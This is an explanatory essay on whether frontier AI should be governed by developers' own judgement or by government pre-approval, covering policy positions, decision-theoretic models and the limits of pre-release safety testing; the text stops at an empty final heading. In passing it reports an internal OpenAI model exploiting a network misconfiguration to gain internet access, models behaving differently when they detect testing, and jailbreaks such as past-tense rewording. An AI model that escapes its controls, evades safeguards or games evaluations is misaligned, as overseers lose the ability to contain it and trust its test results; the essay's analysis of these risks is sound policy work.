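# Developer judgement or government pre-approval: how to govern frontier AI under uncertainty

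## The choice: who decides that a model is safe enough

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, each company still decides largely for itself when a new model is safe enough to release. Governments could leave that decision to the companies and check it through disclosure, audits and lawsuits, or they could forbid release until an official body approves the model. Most of the serious proposals of 2026 fall between these two options.

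### The harms at issue

The debate concerns a short list of very large harms. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's June 2026 summary of its legislative proposals, lists four. A model released without safeguards could make biological weapons substantially easier to develop. A model that finds software flaws at scale could help attackers break into hospitals or the energy grid, though it could also help defenders. A system could act outside its developer's control. AI could also automate AI research, which Anthropic includes because it could amplify the other dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a longer list that adds environmental and geopolitical risk. Testing a single model before release would hardly catch either, which may be why Anthropic's proposal leaves them out. Recent US laws and bills use "catastrophic risk"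 to mean a foreseeable risk that a model contributes materially to mass casualties or very large damage.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The cyber risk already exists. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. There are early, contained cases of loss of control. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network misconfiguration in September 2026 and gained limited internet access. A biological attack carried out with a model's help is still a forecast.

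Ordinary product law, which makes manufacturers pay for defective goods, may not be enough to govern frontier AI. One difficulty is proving causation. Suppose a criminal attacks a hospital using an app that one company built on another company's model. Lorica asks how anyone could separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company deploying it. The harm may also fall on people who never bought anything. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI do not bear the costs of such diffuse harms, and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. For the largest harms, a company may be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages a court might award, so the threat of damages deters it too little. Product law may also fail to cover a model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory, because that model is not on sale.

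### The instruments

Lawyers call a measure *ex ante* if it applies before harm occurs, like testing or licensing, and *ex post* if it applies afterwards, like damages or fines. The table is ordered from least to most state control.

| Instrument | Who decides that the model is safe enough | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer safety framework | The developer | Before release, on its own tests |
| Compulsory disclosure | The developer, in public view | Before release, with incident reports afterwards |
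| Liability | The developer; a court may later find that it was wrong | After harm |
| Outside audit | The developer, with an independent assessor's opinion on record | Before release or at fixed intervals |
| Blocking power | The developer, unless an authority overrules it | Before or after release, when the authority finds cause |
| Pre-approval | The authority | Before every release that the law covers |

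A developer safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies commonly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Astra was the first model that the company placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI both set that threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it. Its policy requires stronger safeguards at that level, both during development and before release.

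Disclosure laws let the developer decide whether a model is safe enough but require it to explain its reasons. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them. Under liability, no official takes part in the decision, but the developer has to consider what it expects a court to make it pay later.

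An audit adds an outside judgement to the developer's own. In one much-discussed version, the auditor is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' models and safeguards. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, explains that government sets the safety outcomes it wants, verifiers check whether a system meets them, and firms that opt in gain a better reputation and sometimes a safe harbour, meaning protection from certain legal claims. Stout is sceptical because verifiers would need access to proprietary systems and authority to compel information and revoke certificates, so this market mechanism would depend on a good deal of state power.

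Much of the present argument depends on the distinction between blocking power and pre-approval, which are easy to confuse. Blocking power is the authority to stop or withdraw a model for cause. Pre-approval, which usually takes the form of a licence, forbids a company to release a model, or in stricter versions to use it internally, until an authority approves it. If an overworked agency does nothing for six months, the company can release its model if the agency has only blocking power, but must wait if the law requires pre-approval. Pre-approval also shifts the burden of proof from the agency, which would otherwise have to show that the model is dangerous, to the company, which has to show that it is safe.

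### Rules, principles and deep uncertainty

Whichever instrument a government picks, it can write the requirement as a rule or as a principle. Anthropic's proposal uses both. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and only at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This is a rule, because computation and financial figures determine whether it applies. The limit on operations is called a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law or policy takes effect. The proposal would also let government block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", which is a principle because somebody has to judge what counts as significant.

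Rules are predictable, but they become outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws on the company's trouble with its own framework. He writes that a company given a fixed list of safety requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% is surely a figure of speech. Anthropic wrote its framework and could change it at will, but a legislature would find the same mistake much harder to undo. Principles adapt more easily, but they give discretion to whoever applies them.

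The choice is hard because it must be made under deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Frontier AI has no record comparable to the decades of claims that insurers use to price car accidents. Even people who follow the field closely disagree about the scale of what governments are supposed to regulate. Amodei thinks that another year or two of the present trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects much less dramatic change. In answer to readers of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the returns to intelligence are very high but not infinitely high, and that he doubts most accounts of existential risk, except those involving engineered pathogens.

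Under these conditions, any regime will make mistakes. It may allow the release of a dangerous model (wrongful release) or hold back a safe one (wrongful delay). Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve this problem, because the effects of a technology are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily, a point Amodei takes from the Collingridge dilemma.

### How positions moved, 2023 to 2026

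In May 2023 licensing was a respectable, even popular, idea in Washington. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he wanted a new agency that could license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes his testimony. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal agency at the same hearing, as the law firm Pillsbury noted at the time.

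Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a legislative framework. The text, from Blumenthal's office, would have required companies building sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. Licensed developers would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants, and people harmed by AI could have sued. The licence conditions concern the company's conduct, and the framework does not plainly state that officials must approve each model before release. Even the best-known licensing plan of 2023 was therefore looser than strict pre-approval.

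Two years later, Altman seemed to have changed sides. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Fortune (2025) described the testimony as very different from his 2023 appearance, which is a fair description of what he said about licensing.

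The U.S. Senate transcript, however, shows a less complete reversal by Altman. The loaded phrase was Cruz's. Altman's reasons concerned training data, chips and the risk of losing customers to a better product; he hardly discussed how an official might test a model. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then said he did not think anybody even on his side was proposing "European style preapproval", and asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said no. He added that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid it could go too far. Licensing had lost its most prominent supporter in the industry, and nobody on the committee was pressing for it.

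The companies supported milder measures. Anthropic backed the disclosure laws in California and New York. Amodei says this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. He argues that a detailed statute would probably have missed the important ones, while disclosure would gather evidence for a better statute later. In an August letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to harmonise its rules with federal and European ones. OpenAI had also committed to evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body.

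Mythos upset this arrangement in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic said the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Ball responded in April with an essay for *The Economist*, which the Foundation for American Innovation carries as *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). He acknowledged that some people doubted the danger, but pointed out that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had joined the effort to patch the flaws Mythos found, and that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had summoned the heads of the banks.

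Ball opposes pauses and bans, and he told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that his big concern is locking in a bad arrangement. But he has never opposed all legislation. The "light touch" in his title refers to how much the state should do, on the assumption that it should do something. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had already argued that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

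The administration's position was also shifting, but less steadily. By late May, some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, attacked this change as having no policy behind it.

Amodei's June essay went further towards government pre-approval than the other heads of large developers had. He argued that transparency had suited the earlier period, but that the risks were now clearly here. He wanted mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold for the four dangers on Anthropic's list, and government power to block or deter the deployment of any model that presents unacceptable risks. He wanted that power limited to the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

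Amodei modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, but it is less strict than the FAA's process. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can enter service. Amodei asks for compulsory tests and a government power to block models, which is not quite the same as requiring developers to wait for approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is reasonable for any company that drafts rules for its own industry, including OpenAI. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that within days the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. It did so without any of the new legislation Amodei was asking for.

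OpenAI has also changed its position, though not to the same one as Anthropic. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework centred on a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of that plan, identifies the main difference from Anthropic's as the evaluator's inability to block deployment under OpenAI's plan. In September Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". A week later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and conceded that frontier laboratories now "largely set their own rules".

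Lehane wants common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also promises that OpenAI will slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. He does not say who would make that decision if OpenAI and the government interpreted the same test results differently.

By the autumn of 2026, with several frontier-safety proposals taking shape in Congress, few participants still defended either extreme. The physicist Max Tegmark comes closest to the strict one. In a debate with Ball hosted by Shapira, he argued that developers of superintelligence should first have to convince independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. By superintelligence he meant systems vastly smarter than people, a narrower class than all new frontier models.

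Even among those who favour the lightest regulation, it is hard to find anyone who wants no governance at all. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary agreement that the White House and leading companies reached in October as in many ways a positive step, but listed questions it left open. A month later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he recommended light-touch legislation that addresses "core concerns". Lorica prefers to rely on existing law but thinks the laboratories should not write their own rules.

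The current dispute is over who makes the final decision, and within what limits. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes delaying heavy regulation while building up the government's capacity, which leaves the decision with developers for now. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the possibility that industry and the administration would settle on a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. OpenAI would make assessment compulsory but has not said that the assessor should be able to stop a release. Anthropic would give the government that power only for four named dangers.

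## Weighing the two errors when the odds are unknown

A compulsory review before release takes time and money every time a company submits a model, but it prevents harm only when the model is dangerous and the reviewers notice. Up to a point, simple arithmetic can show whether the harm prevented justifies the time and money spent.

### The arithmetic of review

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, s the chance that review catches a dangerous model, and H the harm that the model would otherwise do. The expected saving from review is p·s·H. Against this, let b be the benefit that society loses for each day of delay, and d the number of days. Reviewers will also refuse some safe models. If they do so at a rate f, and each wrongful refusal costs L, the expected loss is (1 − p)·f·L. Review pays when

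p·s·H > b·d + (1 − p)·f·L

The left side is the wrongful release that review prevents, and the right side is the wrongful delay that it causes.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 5% of safe ones. Each review takes 30 days, each day of delay costs $50 million, and each wrongful refusal costs $2 billion. Delay then costs $1.5 billion per model, and wrongful refusals add an average of about $0.1 billion. If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, review pays only when p, the probability that a model is dangerous, is above about 2.7%. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the threshold falls to about 0.27%. The table shows how the threshold changes when some of the other numbers change.

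| Review process | H = $10 billion | H = $100 billion | H = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, catches 60% | 26% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 180 days, catches 60% | Never pays | 15% | 1.5% |
| 30 days, catches 20% | 76% | 8.0% | 0.80% |

The quality of the reviewers matters a good deal. The risk must be nearly six times as high to justify a six-month review as to justify a one-month review. But a government can make reviews faster and more accurate, at least to some extent, by hiring better staff. The answer depends most on p and H, which a government cannot learn in the same way.

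Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by far more than the rows of the table do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on the worst risks from AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. Those estimates concerned AI as a whole, and there is, if anything, less evidence about a single new model. Two forecasters who put p at 0.1% and 10% but agree about everything else would reach opposite conclusions about a 30-day review that catches 60% of dangerous models, whether the harm is $100 billion or $1 trillion.

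Developers already test their own models, so s in the formula should count only the dangers that officials would catch and the developer would miss. H should exclude any harm that a rival's model would have caused anyway. Both corrections weaken the case for review. But a developer that expects an inspection may take more care beforehand, which lowers p, and the formula omits this benefit of review.

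With blocking power, most safe models lose no time, so b·d falls towards zero. But the agency may fail to act before release, so s probably falls too.

### Waiting and learning

The calculation so far covers a single decision made on fixed evidence. Governments can also wait for better evidence, and much of the disagreement is about whether they should.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that Amodei cites. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but does not know what its effects will be. By the time it knows them, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Supporters of pre-approval want to act while control is still easy. Opponents reply that officials who act early do not know what to look for, and that a licensing agency also becomes hard to remove once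 companies and lawyers have organised their work around it. Ball's worry about locking in a bad arrangement is the same dilemma applied to the law.

Winter and Bullock start from a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than the laws meant to govern it. They think anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should work hard to keep the government's options open.

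Keeping options open is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) offers a test: a change counts as irreversible if, by the time it has happened, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. If releasing a model would be irreversible in this sense, a government that delays release by a year keeps the choice to refuse it, which it would lose by allowing release today. Economists call the value of keeping that choice "option value". To justify immediate release, the benefits must exceed the expected harm by enough to make up for the lost option value.

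Waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. This is where the economists part company.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser misuses. If the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous, and after 20 such years it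 has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

The best policy in the example is to adopt the technology very slowly. If it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why the more productive technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. And when the benefits are growing quickly, most of their value lies in the distant future, so a short delay now gives up little of it. The result holds only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For smaller harms, faster growth favours faster adoption.

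How to weigh the two errors depends almost entirely on how society learns about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about it arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

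Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made the opposite assumption. In his model, harm can be discovered only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a period of full use brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4, and that the planner values the next period at 90% of the present one. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If adoption is reversible, applying Gans's welfare equation to these numbers supports full adoption at any chance up to about 39%, because it is worth risking one bad period to find out whether to stop. If adoption is permanent, full adoption at the start makes sense only below about 15%. Somewhat above that, the planner should begin with partial adoption and expand if no harm appears.

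The same technology, with the same benefits and dangers, can therefore justify either haste or caution. Neither assumption about learning is right for every harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model can find software flaws before anybody adopts it. They are much less likely to discover there how a hundred million people will use it. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached that many users two months after launch. At that speed, a government that plans to learn from early use has very little time between the first evidence and near-universal adoption.

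### Trial, approval and withdrawal

An obvious compromise is to release a model to a few people, see what happens and then decide. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the most careful defence of this idea.

In their model, the developer expects less harm than the rest of society does, and officials cannot observe how much less. Making the developer pay for any damage would work perfectly if everyone held the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects to pay very little, so it releases too readily. Officials could correct for this with a tax in advance, but they would need to know the developer's true beliefs, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the developer believes.

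The best policy therefore has two stages. The regulator allows full release at once if uncertainty about harm is low. If it is high, the regulator first allows a trial with a limited number of users, then either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw. Guerreiro and his co-authors cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, as a trial of this kind. No law required Anthropic to hold it, which is consistent with their model, where a worried developer runs a trial voluntarily, though a larger one than society would choose.

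This supports a form of pre-approval, but it rests on a generous view of the regulator. The three economists judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs about risk, so in their model the developer is always the one who is too optimistic, and officials are never too pessimistic. If officials exaggerate a danger and hold back a safe model, the economists count the wrongful delay as a success. But under deep uncertainty, people disagree about whether officials' beliefs are any better than developers'.

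Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have also changed their conclusion. In a 2023 working paper with the same title, they found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to reach the best outcome, and favoured testing combined with liability. In 2026 they still accept that making developers pay for damage works well when developers know much more than officials do and the two sides broadly agree about the risks. Their case for approval is strongest when the two sides disagree and harm is hard to trace or too large for the developer to pay for.

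*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product through testing, sale and possible withdrawal. Evidence builds up gradually and raises or lowers everyone's confidence that the product is good. An ideal planner would set three confidence thresholds. During testing, the planner abandons the product if confidence falls below the lowest threshold and launches it if confidence reaches the highest. After launch, the planner withdraws it if confidence falls below the middle one. So evidence too weak to justify launching a product may be enough to keep it on sale. In the model, a firm left to itself would launch the product at once and never withdraw it.

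They then compare liability, withdrawal orders and official authorisation. Their ranking depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures nearly all of the benefit, liability works well by itself. If much of it goes to others, the firm already has too little reason to develop the product, and the threat of damages weakens that incentive further, so authorisation is the better tool. Once the benefit to others is large enough, the regulator should set a lenient standard for approval and remove liability altogether.

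Frontier models may well bring large benefits that their developers cannot charge for. If so, the best policy under this model is an approval that is fairly easy to get, with no damages to pay afterwards. That would disappoint both people who want strict licences and people who want to rely on the courts. Shavell's older comparison of liability and regulation gives more weight to firms that cannot pay for the harm they do. This model leaves that problem out, which is a serious omission for catastrophic risk.

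### Seeing the harm and stopping it in time

Trials and withdrawal orders work only if someone can see the harm in time to stop it. Both groups of economists worked out what happens when no one can, and in each case the scheme loses its more attractive part.

Guerreiro and his co-authors see a trial as useful because the regulator can act on its results. If the regulator cannot reverse the first release, they find that its best option is to allow or forbid each product on the evidence available at the start. This is the single decision in the formula above, with the same two unknowns. Henry and colleagues consider harm that arrives as one large event instead of a slow accumulation of bad news. Until the event, everybody grows more confident that the product is safe. Withdrawal then follows automatically but too late to prevent the damage, so only approval and liability are useful tools.

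The dangers on Anthropic's list fit these assumptions to different degrees. Cyberattacks fit fairly well because they are common, victims usually notice them eventually, and software companies can repair the flaws that attackers use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also cut off a customer or shut down the service. Learning from limited use is sensible under those conditions, although one attack on a power grid could still do enormous damage before anyone responded.

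Trial releases are poorly suited to the risk of a biological attack. An attack might be the first visible sign that a model was dangerous, and withdrawing the model would not stop the pathogen. A small trial would be unlikely to give any warning. If one user in ten million would try to build a weapon, a trial with 100,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, so a trial without incident would be almost no evidence about the risk. Guerreiro and his co-authors allow for something like this in their mathematics, where the number of users needed for reliable information can be as large as the whole population. In that case, a small trial would not be informative, and officials would have to rely on laboratory tests of what the model can do. How far to trust those tests is a separate question.

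All these models treat release or adoption as the moment when danger begins, but loss of control can happen earlier. The OpenAI model that gained limited internet access in September 2026 was an internal one, so a trial with members of the public would have started too late to prevent this. If the worst risks arise during development, a regulator can see them only by looking inside the laboratory.

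Some releases are also irreversible. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. A government can order the developer to take the file down, but it cannot recall the copies. Blocking an open model after release therefore achieves very little, which strengthens the case for deciding beforehand whether it should be released.

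Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients will die during a review that ends in approval. Attackers may exploit a flaw in a hospital's systems that a delayed model would have found. These losses are hard to see because nobody can identify the patients or the hospital in advance, but they are as permanent as the losses from a wrongful release. However, a single wrongful release might kill far more people than a month's delay of one model, so the argument from irreversibility favours caution much more for biological weapons than for ordinary misuse.

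### Deciding without probabilities

If nobody can agree on p, a government can look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever p turns out to be. Analysts call this robust decision-making. One simple rule for choosing such a policy is minimax regret. The analyst works out how much worse each policy does in each possible situation than the best policy for that situation. The government then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

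With the same illustrative numbers and harm of $100 billion, reviewing a safe model wastes about $1.6 billion. Skipping review of a dangerous one saves $1.5 billion in delay but gives up $60 billion of expected protection, a net loss of $58.5 billion. Minimax regret therefore favors review, without requiring an estimate of p.

Suppose the list also includes a situation in which the model is safe and would have helped to contain an epidemic, so that a month's delay costs $100 billion. Review now has the larger possible regret, and the rule recommends skipping it. The recommendation has changed because someone decided to include the epidemic, although nobody has learned anything new about how likely an epidemic or a dangerous model is.

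Adaptive methods are designed to make the initial choice matter less. The government begins with a modest policy and states in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or relax the rules, just as a flood agency might decide in advance the sea level at which it will build a higher barrier. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) apply this approach to new technologies, assuming that the regulator does not know what a developer will learn as it works. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result is a firm cap on development. Below the cap, the developer pays no extra tax for going further, so it has good reason to stop if it discovers something alarming, and at the cap it must stop whatever it has learned.

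The cap protects against "weak optimism", in which a developer grows just confident enough to continue as long as no disaster happens, even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. An ordinary tax on development does not reliably prevent this, and in the worst case the losses have no limit. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend the argument to learning through the passage of time as well as through use. The best policy is then a speed limit, a cap that the regulator moves as evidence comes in. They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, it is the only one that a regulator would not later have reason to replace with a better one.

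These results are useful, but they solve a narrower problem than the one governments face. The policies are robust to uncertainty about what the developer might learn or want, but not to uncertainty about whether the technology is harmful. In both papers, the regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of p, the probability that it is harmful, and the regulator needs that estimate to set the cap. An official who has no idea what p is would know that a cap is the right kind of policy, but not how high to set it.

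In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how long development is delayed. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. He takes the values for his scenario from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the last and most capable model would carry about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. This would take at least 17.2 months, even if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to it. The deadline allows 30 months for everything, including developing the model itself.

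Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario supposes. Gan requires a guarantee to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator "cannot rule out". A regulator who cannot rule out 50% therefore cannot make both promises, though a more confident one who dismisses that possibility may be able to. The mathematics does not show which regulator is right.

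His model also corrects the simple formula, which counts delay only as a loss. Delay can make later models safer if researchers use the time for safety work and that work succeeds, but a month in which an application just sits in a queue has no such benefit.

Robust methods reduce the need for probabilities, but they give considerable power to whoever decides which possibilities count. Legislators can make that decision openly in a statute or leave it to an agency's staff. Anthropic's proposal would write its four dangers into law, and all four are reasons to fear a wrongful release. If an agency had to prepare only for the worst case on that list, it would have little reason to worry about an epidemic that a delayed model might have helped contain.

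## What safety tests can establish before release

When a trial release would be too dangerous, or too small to reveal anything, whoever decides whether to release a model has to rely on laboratory tests. Developers already do this, and officials with the power to approve models would have to do the same. Officials would see much the same evidence as developers, because the developer has the model first and usually runs most of the tests.

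### From a threat to a judgement

Testers begin by choosing a specific threat, because nobody can test a model for danger in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

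Testers then build tasks that stand in for the threat. They cannot ask a model to start an epidemic, so they test it on parts of the work, such as planning how to obtain a virus or answering questions about laboratory images. Experts also work with the model and rate how much it helped.

Testers next need to draw out everything the model can do. A model that refuses a dangerous task gets a low score, but an attacker might find a way around the refusal. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version, without the training that teaches the model to refuse. Scores also depend on time and computing power. In one test of RNA design, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (small pieces of text), worth about $50. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates that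 the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The model might have scored better with a larger budget.

Testers evaluate safeguards separately. Many safeguards are classifiers, programs that scan a conversation and block dangerous requests. Testers try to get past them and count how many harmless requests they block. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively when it launched Fable 5, the public version of an earlier Mythos model, in June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless requests.

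Finally, someone has to infer the risk once the model is in use, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how skilled they are and what else they would need. Test scores don't contain this information.

Tests of both kinds are better at finding danger than at establishing safety. If a model completes a dangerous task even once, it is capable of that task, but a failure may only mean that the model had poor instructions. Similarly, one successful attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but even after a thousand failed attacks, the next one might work.

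### How close current models stand

Anthropic has set marks for three automated tests relevant to CB-1. Mythos 5.1 exceeded them on two.

| Test | Mark for notable ability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Success for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

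Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and treats it as if it has. But the company doubts that good scores on the DNA test mean the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test. On manipulation, the helpful-only version scored within the range for a higher threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. These decisions may well be sound, but they mean that crossing a numerical threshold does not settle whether a model is dangerous.

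The judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends even more on opinion. The biology experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and their median score was 2, meaning that it saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, three teams of general biologists and two teams that included plant disease specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch than to this possible sign that it can replace scarce expertise.

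The outside review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but points out that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. It also criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the biology assessment.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Experts working with that model produced no plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He doubts the method will catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. An official with the same results would also need to answer his question before refusing one company's model and approving another's.

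Cyber tests require less guesswork because a model that breaks into a copy of a real program has already done much of what an attacker would do. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "critical" cyber threshold, and OpenAI later placed it at that level. Tests like these can show quite firmly that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is harder to establish whether safeguards will contain it.

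### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose that testers attack a safeguard 3,000 times and it never fails. If it fails in a fraction q of attempts, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean run leaves open at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 test attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million attempts, testers would need about 30 million attempts without a failure.

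Most of the 10,000 failures would not lead to disaster, because most people who got a forbidden answer would be curious, incompetent or doing legitimate research. But the calculation rests on several assumptions that favour the developer.

The limit on the failure rate depends on the trials being independent and on the testers recognising every failure. If the testers used 3,000 rewordings of just 30 requests, and all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, they have in effect run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to almost 10%. If the testers miss half of the failures, the limit doubles.

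The most doubtful assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Attackers keep trying until something works rather than picking requests at random. They can then share the successful method, and the safeguards' failure rate among people who copy it may be close to 100%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

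Finally, the limit applies only to the system the testers examined. If the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or connects it to new tools, the earlier trials may provide little evidence about the new failure rate.

### From test scores to a real laboratory

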